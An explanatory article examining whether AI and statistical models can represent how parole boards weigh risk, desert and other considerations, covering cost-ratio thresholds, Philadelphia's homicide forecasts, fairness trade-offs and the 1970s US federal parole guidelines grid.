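# Can AI model how competing considerations are weighed in high-stakes decisions such as parole?

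## What does a parole board weigh, and what would it mean to model that?

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the end of a sentence, usually under supervision and by decision of a board. Where parole is discretionary, the board may refuse it, and a refusal can mean years more in prison before the next hearing. Board members have to weigh public safety, the applicant's liberty, what the crime deserves, how far the applicant has changed, and the victims. These considerations have no common unit of measurement. Judges who set bail or pass sentence face a similar task, as do doctors who allocate organs or choose which patient to treat first.

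Many parole boards already consult a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss court. Risk is one of several considerations. It is harder to say whether a formula or an AI system could also model how boards weigh risk against the others, and the answer depends on what boards do in practice.

### Who decides, and under what test

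*Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) counts 35 US states with discretionary parole for many or most prison sentences. The count includes Louisiana, which all but abolished discretionary parole in August 2024, and California, which ended it for most prisoners in 1977. California still holds thousands of parole hearings a year, many of them for people serving life sentences with the possibility of parole.

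California's governor appoints 21 parole commissioners and the state Senate confirms them for three-year terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Release of sex offenders leads to clash over parole board confirmations* (2026). *The Parole Hearing Process*, from the state corrections department (CDCR), describes the hearing. One or two commissioners sit with a deputy commissioner, who is an administrative law judge. The applicant has a lawyer. The county prosecutor may attend and give an opinion, and victims and their relatives may make statements. Before the hearing, a psychologist on the board's staff writes an assessment that rates the applicant's risk of future violence as low, moderate or high. The psychologist uses a structured guide called the HCR-20, but the rating is a professional judgement, not a sum of points. Hearings last two and a half hours on average. If the board refuses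 parole, the next hearing follows in 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 years. The governor can reverse the board's decision in murder cases.

The law requires a panel to grant parole unless it finds that the applicant currently poses an unreasonable risk of danger to society, according to the state's entry in the Prison Policy Initiative's *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary parole systems, 2025* (2025).

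In England and Wales, a single Parole Board decides on parole using a dossier of reports and, in many cases, an oral hearing before a panel. In 2023/24 it held 8,684 oral hearings, released 4,370 prisoners and kept 11,355 in prison, according to the chair's foreword to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24*. Under section 237A of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, the board must not direct release unless it considers that there is "no more than a minimal risk" of a further offence that would cause serious harm. Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime, says this wording dates from 3 February 2025.

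A California panel must release a prisoner unless it finds an unreasonable danger, while an English panel must refuse release unless it finds the risk minimal. Legislators put no number on "unreasonable" or "minimal", but each word implies a view of how bad it is to release a dangerous prisoner compared with keeping a safe one in prison.

### Factors without weights

Both jurisdictions give panels a list of things to consider. California's is in CDCR's *Information Considered at a Parole Suitability Hearing*.

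| Consideration | California | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of new offending | The legal test; a psychologist's rating assists the panel | The legal test, and also a listed matter |
| The offence | An especially cruel crime counts against release | Nature and seriousness of this and any earlier offence |
| Conduct in prison | Serious misconduct counts against, good behaviour for | Conduct in prison or on licence |
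| Remorse and insight | Remorse and understanding of the crime count for release | Absent from the statutory list, which is open-ended |
| Victims | The panel considers their statements | The board must have particular regard to their protection |
| Release plans | Realistic plans and marketable skills count for release | Nearest item: the risk of breaching licence conditions |

Neither list states how much weight each consideration carries against the others. Under California's regulation, the importance of any circumstance is "left to the judgment of the panel". The closest thing to a stated weight is a requirement that panels give "great weight" to the immaturity, at the time of the crime, of people who offended when young. Even then, the panel refuses parole if it still finds an unreasonable risk.

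English guidance is more elaborate but also leaves the weighing to the panel. The Parole Board's *Decision Making Framework Guidance*, in its 2023 version, covers past offending, present evidence of change and how manageable the risk will be in future. The Board's *Decision Writing Guidance* requires panels to decide first whether a piece of information is relevant and then how much weight it deserves. In the case of the serial sex offender John Worboys, the High Court likewise called a complex risk assessment "quintessentially a matter of judgment for the panel itself", a line repeated in *Bailey and Morris Annex B* (2023).

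Wang's survey suggests that this is normal in parole law. All 35 states require boards to consider the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history, or both. About half of the statutes mention conduct in prison, programmes or treatment. In 24 states the core standard is, or closely resembles, a "reasonable probability" that the applicant will obey the law. Wang works for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns for more release, and her view that boards fixate on the original crime is an advocate's reading. Her tally of statutory language does not depend on that view and is easier to check.

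A few states come closer to using a formula. Wang found that some states' guidelines consist of a single worksheet that produces one score. In Hawaii, the board must release applicants whom a risk assessment rates as low risk, unless certain exceptions apply or the board can show good cause to refuse. Boards often depart from such guidelines. In Alabama and West Virginia, the boards granted fewer releases than the guidelines recommended in every month that Wang plotted.

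The seriousness of the offence is the hardest consideration to model because it can count against release in two ways. A brutal crime may be evidence that the person is still dangerous, and it may also be a reason to think that they deserve to stay in prison, whatever the danger. English panels may use it only as evidence of danger. *A Practical Guide to Parole Board Proceedings* (Kingham and Turner, 2024) explains that the board has no concern with the punitive part of a sentence. The California Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *In re Lawrence* (2008). The governor had blocked the release of a woman despite overwhelming evidence of her rehabilitation, and the court held that a grave offence long in the past did not by itself show that she was still dangerous.

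Some parole boards openly consider how much punishment a crime deserves. The guidelines of six state boards, including New York's and Montana's, include the question of whether release would "depreciate" or "diminish" the seriousness of the crime. Montana's published parole refusals cite this ground and "Strong Objection from Criminal Justice Agencies", which Wang could not find among the state's statutory factors. Netanel Dagan has studied the moral side of parole in nearly 500 Israeli hearings.

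Some pressures on commissioners don't appear in any list of factors. In June 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, California's Senate reconfirmed five commissioners on party lines after Republicans attacked the board for granting parole to a man with 16 convictions for kidnapping and child molestation. One Democrat replied that decisions must rest on current risk, not the seriousness of the original offence. Three months later, Wolffe (2026) reported in *Two California parole board members were quietly ousted* that two commissioners had lost their posts, without a public vote, after a backlash over their decisions to release men convicted of sex crimes against children. Commissioners run no comparable risk when they deny parole to someone harmless, because nobody will see what that person would have done outside.

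### California's falling grant rate

California panels granted parole in 39% of hearings in 2018 and in roughly 35% from 2019 to 2021, according to CalMatters' *Many California prisoners get a second chance*, an article by a non-profit news outlet. The Board of Parole Hearings' *Report of Significant Events 2024* (2025) puts the rate at 35% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, and the Board of Parole Hearings' *2025 Report of Significant Events* (2026) at 24% in 2025, or 832 grants in 3,458 hearings. (As a share of the 7,882 hearings that the board scheduled, many of which applicants waived or the board postponed, the 2025 figure is 11%. Comparisons between states go wrong easily on this point.)

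Few people the board releases are convicted again. Of 6,220 life-sentence prisoners paroled between mid-2011 and mid-2020, 2.7% had any new conviction within three years, and 0.5% had a new felony conviction for a crime against a person. CalMatters concluded from this that 97% "never reoffend", but a three-year count of convictions cannot support that claim.

The figures are not quite enough to show that the board is far too strict, because they cover only people whom panels had judged safe. Reoffending can be observed only in people who were released, a problem researchers call selective labels, so no one knows how the refused applicants would have behaved. The figures are still relevant to the recent decline. The people released in the two years to mid-2020, when panels were granting parole in more than a third of hearings, had new-conviction rates of 2.2% and 2.9%, so later panels could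 prevent little reoffending by refusing more applicants of the same kind. But the applicants may have changed. The experts whom CalMatters interviewed gave no single cause for the decline, but they pointed to more elderly applicants who struggle to put insight and remorse into words, and to files that now include medical records, unemployment fraud and the avoidance of restitution payments.

The psychologists' ratings plainly matter. In 2025 panels granted parole in 53% of hearings for applicants rated low-risk, 25% for moderate and 1% for high. Still, panels refused nearly half of the low-risk group. The Board of Parole Hearings' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) states that the assessment "does not dictate the outcome", referring to hearings on whether to recommend a shorter sentence, which use the same legal standard as parole. A panel that refuses a low-risk applicant may be giving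 weight to something other than risk, or it may have formed a different view of the risk, since the rating can be up to three years old by the day of the hearing. The totals cannot separate these explanations. They also cannot explain why the grant rate was 20% when a victim or relative attended and 24% overall, because victims may attend more often in the most serious cases.

### Three things a model could aim at

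"Modelling parole" can mean forecasting how a release would turn out, predicting the board's decision, or working out what the board should decide.

Thomas killed a man during a robbery in 1996, when he was 29. He is now 59, and the board's psychologist rates him low risk. He has gone twenty years without a fight and has a place waiting in a hostel. His file also shows that he had his family send money through another prisoner's account so that half of it wouldn't be deducted for the restitution he owes. The victim's sister attends the hearing and asks the panel to refuse parole.

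A forecast of the outcome might put Thomas's chance of a new conviction within three years at 3%. A model trained on past decisions might put his chance of parole at 40%, and so predict a refusal, because recent panels have tended to refuse parole in similar cases. Neither number determines what the panel should do. Under the same legal test, one member could release him because they think dodging restitution has nothing to do with violence, while another could refuse him because they see it as a lack of remorse and therefore a sign of danger. In Montana, a member could accept the 3% estimate and still refuse on the ground that release would diminish the seriousness of a murder. Later events would not show who was right either. Even if Thomas robbed a shop after his release, the 3% could have been a sound estimate, and release the right decision given what the panel knew.

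Each aim requires different data. To forecast outcomes, a developer needs records of what people did after release, which are missing for anyone who was refused (the "selective labels" problem). The developer must also choose which outcomes to count, and in California the figure changes from 2.7% to 0.5% depending on the definition. Predicting the board requires past decisions, which include refusals, but 4,424 of the hearings that California scheduled in 2025 ended without a panel granting or denying parole. The reasons behind decisions are harder to get, and Wang found only four states that publish them online, Utah's in very limited form. A model that predicted the board perfectly would also reproduce any fear of a backlash that had shaped the board's decisions. Past records can't show what the board ought to decide, so somebody has to supply the weights through legislation, by asking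 people or by argument.

### What the file holds, and what the panel sees

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, compares how a tool and a judge forecast an outcome, Y. The tool's forecast, f(X), uses only recorded facts, X, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's forecast, g(X, U, ε), also depends on unrecorded information, U, which the judge can see but the tool's data lack, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. It is also affected by noise, ε, which covers fatigue and other influences that carry little or no information about the outcome. Whether the judge gains more from U than they lose from ε has to be measured.

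In parole decisions, U and ε are hard to separate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class remorse as information and demeanour as noise, but a panel judges remorse largely by demeanour. Recorded facts can also be wrong. In 2025, after learning that some prison drug tests might have given false positives for opiates, California's parole board searched for refusals that could have depended on them. Its lawyers narrowed 461 hearings to 99 in which the applicant had tested positive in the relevant months, read the transcripts, and sent 15 cases for further review. Thirteen of those applicants were referred for a new hearing.

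The scheme so far describes prediction. When judges then make a decision, they may also weigh deterrence and retribution, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. Two panels with the same X, the same U and the same forecast can still reach different decisions because their weights differ.

Points-based scores are the oldest and most common of several kinds of tool. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, has nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. COMPAS, a commercial tool, seems close to a weighted sum, judging by outside reconstructions, though its maker publishes little about it. The weights in such a score reflect how strongly each fact predicts the outcome, not how much it should matter morally. A heavy weight on youth, for example,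 means only that young people reoffend more.

Machine-learned forecasts take more of their structure from the data. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other working example of advanced machine learning in this field. They also found mixed evidence that such methods predict crime better than the older ones. One reason they suggest is that the inputs are few and simple, so there are few complex patterns to find.

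Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can read a case file and write a reasoned recommendation. They can take in hearing transcripts, letters and psychologists' reports, so some of what counts as U for a points-based score becomes part of X, but they can't use information that nobody wrote down. A user can ask the same model for Thomas's chance of reconviction, the board's likely decision or the right decision. The model will answer each question fluently, but checking each answer requires different evidence.

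## Can the seriousness of a wrong decision be written as a number?

When parole panels agree on how likely someone is to reoffend but disagree on whether to release them, a single number can express part of their disagreement. A panel can err by releasing someone who reoffends or by refusing to release someone who would not have. The cost ratio is how many times worse the panel considers one mistake than the other.

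### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an applicant would reoffend after release, R the cost of a harmful release and D the cost of a needless refusal. Release does harm only if the applicant reoffends, so its expected cost is p × R. Refusal does harm only if the applicant would have been safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Release has the lower expected cost when

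p × R < (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to p < D / (D + R).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. R and D don't need units, because only their ratio affects the result. If a harmful release is four times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

| Cost ratio (R:D) | Threshold | Applicant at 5% risk | Applicant at 15% risk | Applicant at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
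| 1:1 | 50% | Release | Release | Release |
| 4:1 | 20% | Release | Release | Refuse |
| 10:1 | About 9% | Release | Refuse | Refuse |

The forecasts are the same in every row. For the applicant with a 15% forecast, a 4:1 ratio gives release an expected loss of 0.6 and refusal 0.85, counting one needless refusal as 1. At 10:1, the expected loss from release rises to 1.5 while refusal stays at 0.85, so the better decision changes from release to refusal. Better evidence about this applicant would give the same decision under both ratios only if it moved the forecast below 9% or above 20%.

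The rule can also be used to infer a ratio from a decision. Thomas, the 59-year-old in the earlier example, has a 3% chance of a new conviction. A member who refuses him on grounds of risk alone must hold that a harmful release is more than 97/3, or about 32, times as bad as a needless refusal. Suppose the member cares only about felonies against a person, and Thomas's chance of one is 0.5%, the rate among the life-sentence prisoners California released. The ratio must then exceed 199. That may be defensible if the feared crime is murder, but is much harder to defend if it is a fight outside a bar. An English panel that read "no more than a minimal risk" as 2% would be applying a ratio of 49:1.

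The derivation assumes that refusal prevents the offence, though refusal may only postpone it. It also assumes that correct decisions have no drawbacks, but prison costs money and deprives people of liberty even when the panel was right to refuse. R and D should therefore stand for how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one.

The rule also needs calibrated forecasts, meaning that about 15% of the applicants who receive a 15% forecast should reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. Researchers more often report the area under the curve, which measures how well a tool ranks people. A tool could rank every applicant correctly while forecasting twice their actual risk. An applicant with a 5% risk would then receive a 10% forecast and exceed a 9% threshold.

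### What goes into R and D

Decision criticality is how much harm a wrong decision does, to whom, and how far it can be undone. Someone has to translate all three into R and D.

The most obvious part of a wrong decision's seriousness is the severity of the predicted offence. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) complain in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* that forecasters commonly count any new offence as recidivism, "no matter how minor". A panel can avoid this by giving each outcome its own probability and harm score. Suppose it scores a needless refusal as 1, a theft as 1 and a serious assault as 50. If an applicant has a 14% chance of committing a theft and a 1% chance of committing a serious assault, the expected harm of release is 0.64, below the 0.85 for refusal. If the chances are 12% and 3%, the expected harm of release is 1.62, although the total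 chance of reoffending is still 15%.

Nobody can undo a killing, and although a panel can revisit a refusal, it can't give back the years in between. In California that wait is 3 to 15 years, so D differs greatly between applicants. For Thomas, a 15-year refusal could last most of the rest of his life. A single ratio for everyone ignores these differences. *Binary choice with asymmetric loss* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal rule when losses vary, which is to compare each person's probability with a threshold computed from the losses in that person's case. The mathematics is manageable, but it is harder to say how much each circumstance should move the threshold.

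The two harms also fall on different people. A harmful release hurts a victim whom the panel usually can't identify in advance, while a needless refusal hurts the applicant and the applicant's family. The formula adds these harms together as if the same person bore both.

Harmful releases are also easier to see than needless refusals. The Pennsylvania Gazette, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, describes the case of Michael Eric Ballard, a parolee whose release ended in four deaths, and warns that such errors can push decision-makers to "err in the opposite direction". In 2008 Pennsylvania's governor called for a review of the prison and parole system after two parolees shot dead two police officers, according to *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016), which evaluates forecasts the state's parole board later received. To identify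 needless refusals, by contrast, Laqueur and Copus (2024) had to use an algorithm to estimate which refused applicants were low-risk. They concluded that many such people stay in prison past their minimum sentence.

An official's stated ratio may therefore mix harm to the public with harm to the official's career. The formula works with either, and an outsider who sees only "10:1" can't separate them. A later panel can correct a mistaken refusal, but it gets no sign that the earlier panel was wrong, which weakens the argument that refusal is the safer choice.

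A ratio also omits the absolute size of the stakes. Suppose that 4:1 is right both for a bail decision, where a needless refusal means a week in jail, and for a parole decision, where it means three more years in prison. The threshold is 20% in both. For a person at 15% risk, release is the better choice, with an expected harm equal to 0.6 needless refusals, which is also the most that perfect foresight could prevent on average. That is about four days in jail in the bail case and nearly two years in prison in the parole case. The larger stakes are a good reason to pay for a lawyer, a psychologist's report and a long hearing before deciding on parole, even though the threshold is the same.

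### Asking officials for the number

Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has asked officials this question. The best-documented case is Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department, which supervised about 50,000 people and wanted to identify those likely to kill.

Berk and colleagues used records of more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004 to try to forecast who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Among the 30,000 cases they used to build the model, 322 people, or 1.1%, were charged. Forecasting "no homicide" for everyone would have been right about 99% of the time but useless to the department. A logistic regression did almost the same, flagging only two people, one of them wrongly.

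The researchers then asked the department's administrators how serious each error would be. The administrators thought missing a future killer would be very serious. They were not very worried about false alarms, because a person wrongly flagged would only receive closer supervision and more services. "When pushed to quantify", they broadly agreed that missing a future killer was 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

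To build this into the forecast, Berk's team used a random forest, in which each tree learns from a random sample of cases. They changed the mix of each sample to give homicide cases more influence than their true frequency would. By trial and error, they looked for a mix that produced about ten false alarms for every miss. The final model caught 137 of the 322 and missed 185. It made 1,764 false alarms, or about 9.5 for every miss. The administrators and others involved had no misgivings about the results at any ratio between 7:1 and 12:1.

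Of the 1,901 people the model flagged, 7.2% were later charged with homicide or attempted homicide. That is more than six times the average rate, but a reader who saw "homicide" in the forecast column might assume a rate far above 7%. The label combined a prediction with the administrators' view of which mistakes matter.

Paul Seed of King's College London objected to the method in *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009). He argued that the department had said how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, and that ten false alarms for every miss is instead a ratio of error counts. Under the threshold rule, treating a miss as ten times as bad means flagging each person whose probability is at least 9.09%. Seed then added up the errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10. The random forest totaled 3,614 and the logistic regression that flagged almost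 nobody totaled 3,211, so the logistic regression was better by the department's own stated values.

The group the forest flagged had a homicide-charge rate of 7.2%, below the 9.09% threshold, which supports Seed's criticism. The model made 1,764 false alarms for 137 correct flags, so it is worth using only if catching one future killer justifies about 13 false alarms. In Philadelphia, a false alarm made someone eligible for a unit that offered therapy and job training, where each officer had fewer than 20 cases instead of 150 to 200. Seed had assumed it meant needless imprisonment. The administrators may well have thought that one correct flag justified 13 false alarms of this kind, in which case their "10" poorly reflected what they valued.

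Seed recommended leaving the forecast as a probability and applying the cost ratio afterwards, which works with any method that produces probabilities. This has a clear advantage for parole because two members with different values can use the same forecast, and a change in the ratio doesn't require a new model. Berk's team also had a separate reason to prefer a forest, which was that the risk of a homicide charge fell steeply between the ages of about 18 and 30 and then levelled off, and standard regressions fit such patterns badly.

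The department's ratio later fell. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the models the department used on incoming cases from 2009, which predicted a wider set of serious offences, including robbery, aggravated assault and sexual crimes. The department's leaders again began with 10:1. Staff could supervise about 15% of the caseload at the high-risk level, and an early model built on that ratio put far more people than that in the high-risk group. After several rebuilds, the ratio settled near 2.6:1, with 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses in 119,935 cases.

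The leaders accepted more misses because they had too few officers, and nothing in this account suggests that they had come to think serious crimes less harmful. The shortage also constrained how they defined risk. A five-year forecast, for example, would have made the group of actual serious offenders larger than the department could manage. The ratio of 2.6 therefore partly reflects staffing, and a shortage of prison places could push a parole board towards a lower ratio in the same way.

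In other studies, the ratio depends on the forecast. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) treats a missed violent arrest as 8 times worse than a false alarm. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) uses 5:1 for predicting no arrest when someone is later arrested for a violent crime, and 2:1 for predicting a nonviolent arrest in the same case. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019), the officials responsible for arraignments, the first court appearances after arrest, provisionally chose 1:1.

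Which error counts as more serious can differ between models. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats a false prediction that someone will miss court as twice as serious as a false prediction that they will appear. *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) gives no number in its summary, but its model requires stronger evidence to class a defendant as a good risk than as a bad one.

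Several of these ratios are illustrations that the researchers thought broadly matched officials' preferences. The evidence that officials can state a ratio and then work with it comes mostly from one department in Philadelphia, where the ratio changed from 10 to 2.6.

### The same arithmetic in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient might have cancer and a biopsy would show whether they do. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether a prediction model helps with such choices. Their method starts from a threshold, the lowest chance of cancer at which a patient would accept a biopsy. A patient with a threshold of 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, since 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

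The method then scores a model by its net benefit. With n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

At a 10% threshold, each needless biopsy subtracts one-ninth as much from a model's score as a correctly identified cancer adds. Giving nobody a biopsy scores zero, so a model with a negative score does worse than that.

The same formula applies to the Philadelphia figures. At 10:1, the homicide model scores 137 correct flags minus a tenth of its 1,764 false alarms, or about −39 in 30,000 cases, which is Seed's objection in another form. At 2.6:1, the later model scores 7,112 − 11,700 / 2.6, or 2,612 in 119,935 cases, equivalent to about two correct flags per 100 people with no false alarms. Both calculations assume that closer supervision prevents the offence, and Berk and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether it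 would.

Vickers and Elkin's decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, which is useful when people disagree about the ratio. If a model beats the alternatives at every ratio that anyone seriously defends, a hospital or a parole board can adopt it without agreeing on one. The curve helps less with a particular applicant, because someone with a 15% risk would still be released at 4:1 and kept in prison at 10:1.

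Medicine also has an advantage over parole because the same patient risks both a needless biopsy and a missed cancer, and so can reasonably choose the threshold. In parole, the prisoner risks being held needlessly, while other people risk being harmed by a mistaken release.

### When fair treatment means two things

A parole board may also want its errors to fall fairly on different groups. This is hard even with a tool that performs equally well for each group by two reasonable standards.

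Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B will. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Safe people the tool flags | 20 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
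| False-positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A safe person in group A is four times as likely to receive a false flag as a safe person in group B. No bug or hidden use of group membership is needed to produce the gap. Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in 2017. If b is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flags that are correct and c the share of reoffenders caught, then

false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × c.

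If groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool that catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, with the same share of its flags correct, will have unequal false-positive rates. To lower group A's false-positive rate to 10% while keeping 60% of its flags correct, the tool could catch only 15% of that group's reoffenders.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for probability scores in 2016. If two groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a score that is calibrated within each group must have different averages in the two groups for people who reoffend, for people who don't, or for both.

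These theorems bear on a dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk score. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated higher risk. Critics replied that this comparison is misleading when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) challenge the rates themselves in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, arguing that there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crime. If police are more likely to arrest members of group A for the same conduct, part of its count of 50 "reoffenders" is due to policing, and the true gap between the groups is smaller than 50 to 20.

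The arithmetic still holds despite this objection, because it applies to whatever outcome the tool's developers choose to count. But the objection undermines the claim that making a tool fairer must make it less accurate. Berk and Elzarka state that one can prove it impossible to optimise both at once. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a constraint which makes a tool worse at predicting rearrest can leave it no worse, or even better, at predicting violent crime. They reject the standard of accuracy used in such a proof, which is the recorded outcome.

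Making decisions fairer can mean using a different cost ratio for each group. A board that uses one threshold for everyone treats a needless refusal as equally serious in both groups. To equalise false-positive rates, it would usually have to require a higher risk before refusing members of group A, which means treating a needless refusal as worse for them. Some people would defend that as a correction for heavier policing. A model can help estimate how many more offences the board would miss as a result. Berk's team, for example, found that removing race from the Philadelphia homicide forecasts raised error by 2%, and left the city's residents and leaders to decide whether the change was worth the extra error.

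### What the ratio leaves out, and who may set it

A cost ratio compares two mistakes about the future. A Montana board member who refuses parole because release would diminish the seriousness of a murder may have made neither mistake. Desert, or what the prisoner deserves as punishment, is an aim that the model's target omits.

One could try to add desert as a fixed amount, S, that counts against release, so that the panel releases only when p × R + S < (1 − p) × D. With R at 10, D at 1 and S at 0.5, the threshold drops from about 9% to 4.5%. But a low enough risk can then outweigh desert, and if S reaches 1, the panel can never release anyone, however safe. People who believe in deserved punishment usually want neither result. They want the prisoner to serve a certain time whatever the risk, and the crime to stop counting as a reason for more time after that.

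Promises raise a different problem. Imagine two applicants at 5% risk. One spent twenty years in treatment and education because prison staff told him that reform would count. The other made no effort but grew old. Age was the most important predictor in the Philadelphia homicide model, so the second man's low forecast is realistic. The threshold rule treats them alike. If the board owes the first man something, it is because of what the staff told him, and that would be true even if his efforts had not changed his forecast. Some philosophers doubt that such a claim can be compared with risk on any scale.

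Somebody needs the authority to choose the ratio for the part of the decision it covers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of a threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter", so expertise in forecasting doesn't give someone that authority. In Philadelphia, the ratio came from administrators. They had to find staff for every false alarm, and the public judged their department by the murders committed by people under its supervision. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* reports that the people consulted usually agree on a ratio quickly, but acknowledges that different groups might choose differently. Quick agreement among colleagues who share a budget is weak evidence that victims, prisoners or voters would accept the same ratio.

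A forecast used to make decisions implies a number even when nobody states it. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* points out that researchers who use the default settings of ordinary logistic regression are accepting a ratio of 1:1, which few officials would choose. Berk and colleagues argue that a statistical forecast is at least "transparent and debatable", whereas officials' informal forecasts contain errors that nobody measures. The same argument applies to the ratio, because a legislature could write a threshold into parole law, and voters and courts could then argue about it. The legislature would also have to admit how many harmless people it was prepared to keep in prison to prevent one crime, which at a 9% threshold is about ten at the margin.

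Berk notes that Pennsylvania's statute instead required board members to use their own discretion in weighting the features of each case. If they applied a roughly consistent ratio, their decisions are the only place to look for it.

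## Do judges and parole boards follow rules that a model can recover from their decisions?

Board members may apply a cost ratio they have never stated, and they may also give consistent weight to remorse or a brutal offence without saying so. Researchers try to recover such weights by recording the facts of each past case and what the official decided, then fitting a model that reproduces the decisions as closely as possible. If changing a fact changes the model's output, that fact appears to have influenced the official.

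Suppose a regression on one board's decisions shows that each step up a scale of offence severity cuts the odds of release to a quarter, while each step up a risk scale halves them. In effect, the board gives one step of severity the same weight as two steps of risk, even if none of its members has ever thought about how the two compare.

The method works only if the facts vary independently, but the seriousness of a crime and the attendance of victims may vary together. The facts must also be recorded, because if an important one is missing, the model may attribute its influence to something else.

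### A grid drawn from a board's own past

In January 1973 Maurice Sigler, chairman of the US Board of Parole, told a conference that parole boards could easily list the factors they considered. "But, do we know the weights we give to these factors?" he asked. He didn't know, for example, whether a good military record outweighed a history of drinking. His speech became the preface to a 1973 report by the Parole Decision-Making Project, in which researchers worked with the board. Sigler proposed inferring the weights from how long the board had kept different people in prison. The board mostly decided when to release federal prisoners, not whether to, so its decisions could be measured in months, which gave the researchers a common unit for factors that otherwise had none.

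Asking members what mattered to them had been less informative. *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*, by Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues (1974), reports a survey in which parole board members rated the importance of 101 items. Federal members ranked a statistical prediction of parole violation 68th. The researchers then had members who handled young offenders rate each case, as they decided it, on the severity of the offence, the prisoner's prospects on parole, discipline in prison and participation in programmes. At first hearings, members' own ratings of severity and prospects were enough to predict "fairly accurately" how long the board would wait before its next review.

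The project turned this finding into a grid and filled it with typical times from the board's decisions over the previous two years. The board tried the grid in one region from October 1972 and extended it to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. Each row is a level of offence severity, and each column is a band of the "salient factor score", which runs from 0 to 11 and depends on nine facts, including earlier convictions, heroin dependence and recent employment. The table shows three of the six rows for adults, in months served before release. The figures come from *Federal Parole Guidelines* by Hoffman (1975), a researcher at the board.

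| Offence severity | Very good prospects (9–11) | Good (6–8) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (e.g. minor theft) | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Moderate (e.g. theft of a car) | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| Very high (e.g. robbery) | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |

Researchers built the score behind the columns from what released prisoners went on to do. In a test on 1,581 of them, 91% of the "very good" group and 55% of the "poor" group went two years without a return to prison for a parole violation or a new sentence of 60 days or more. The months came instead from the board's usual practice, so they reflect how much members thought severity and risk should count.

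A reader can work out the weights from the table. Moving from very good to poor prospects adds 6 months at the midpoint of the range for minor theft and 29 months for robbery. The board may have added more time for robbery because it thought a robber who reoffended would probably rob again, which would make a mistaken release more harmful. Or it may have simply doubled everyone's term for poor prospects, since the time roughly doubles for both offenses.

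Hearing panels could go outside the range if they gave reasons. Hoffman reports that they did so in 16.2% of 5,993 first hearings in early 1975, slightly more often to shorten the time than to lengthen it. One panel exceeded the range of 26 to 32 months for a man convicted of several car thefts because he had belonged to a large criminal conspiracy and had two recent disciplinary offences. Other panels released people early for serious illness, for exceptional progress in prison, or because they judged someone a better risk than the score implied. Prisoners refused parole received their severity rating, an item-by-item score and the reasons for any departure, which is more than most applicants learn today.

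The other 83.8% is weaker evidence of a stable rule than it looks, partly because it includes cases in which the minimum or maximum sentence forced the outcome. The panels also had the grid in front of them, so their decisions show that they followed it but can't show how well it described the board's earlier practice.

The board gave no range for the most serious offences, including deliberate killings, because such cases were few and varied too much. Thomas, who killed a man during a robbery, might have fallen into this category.

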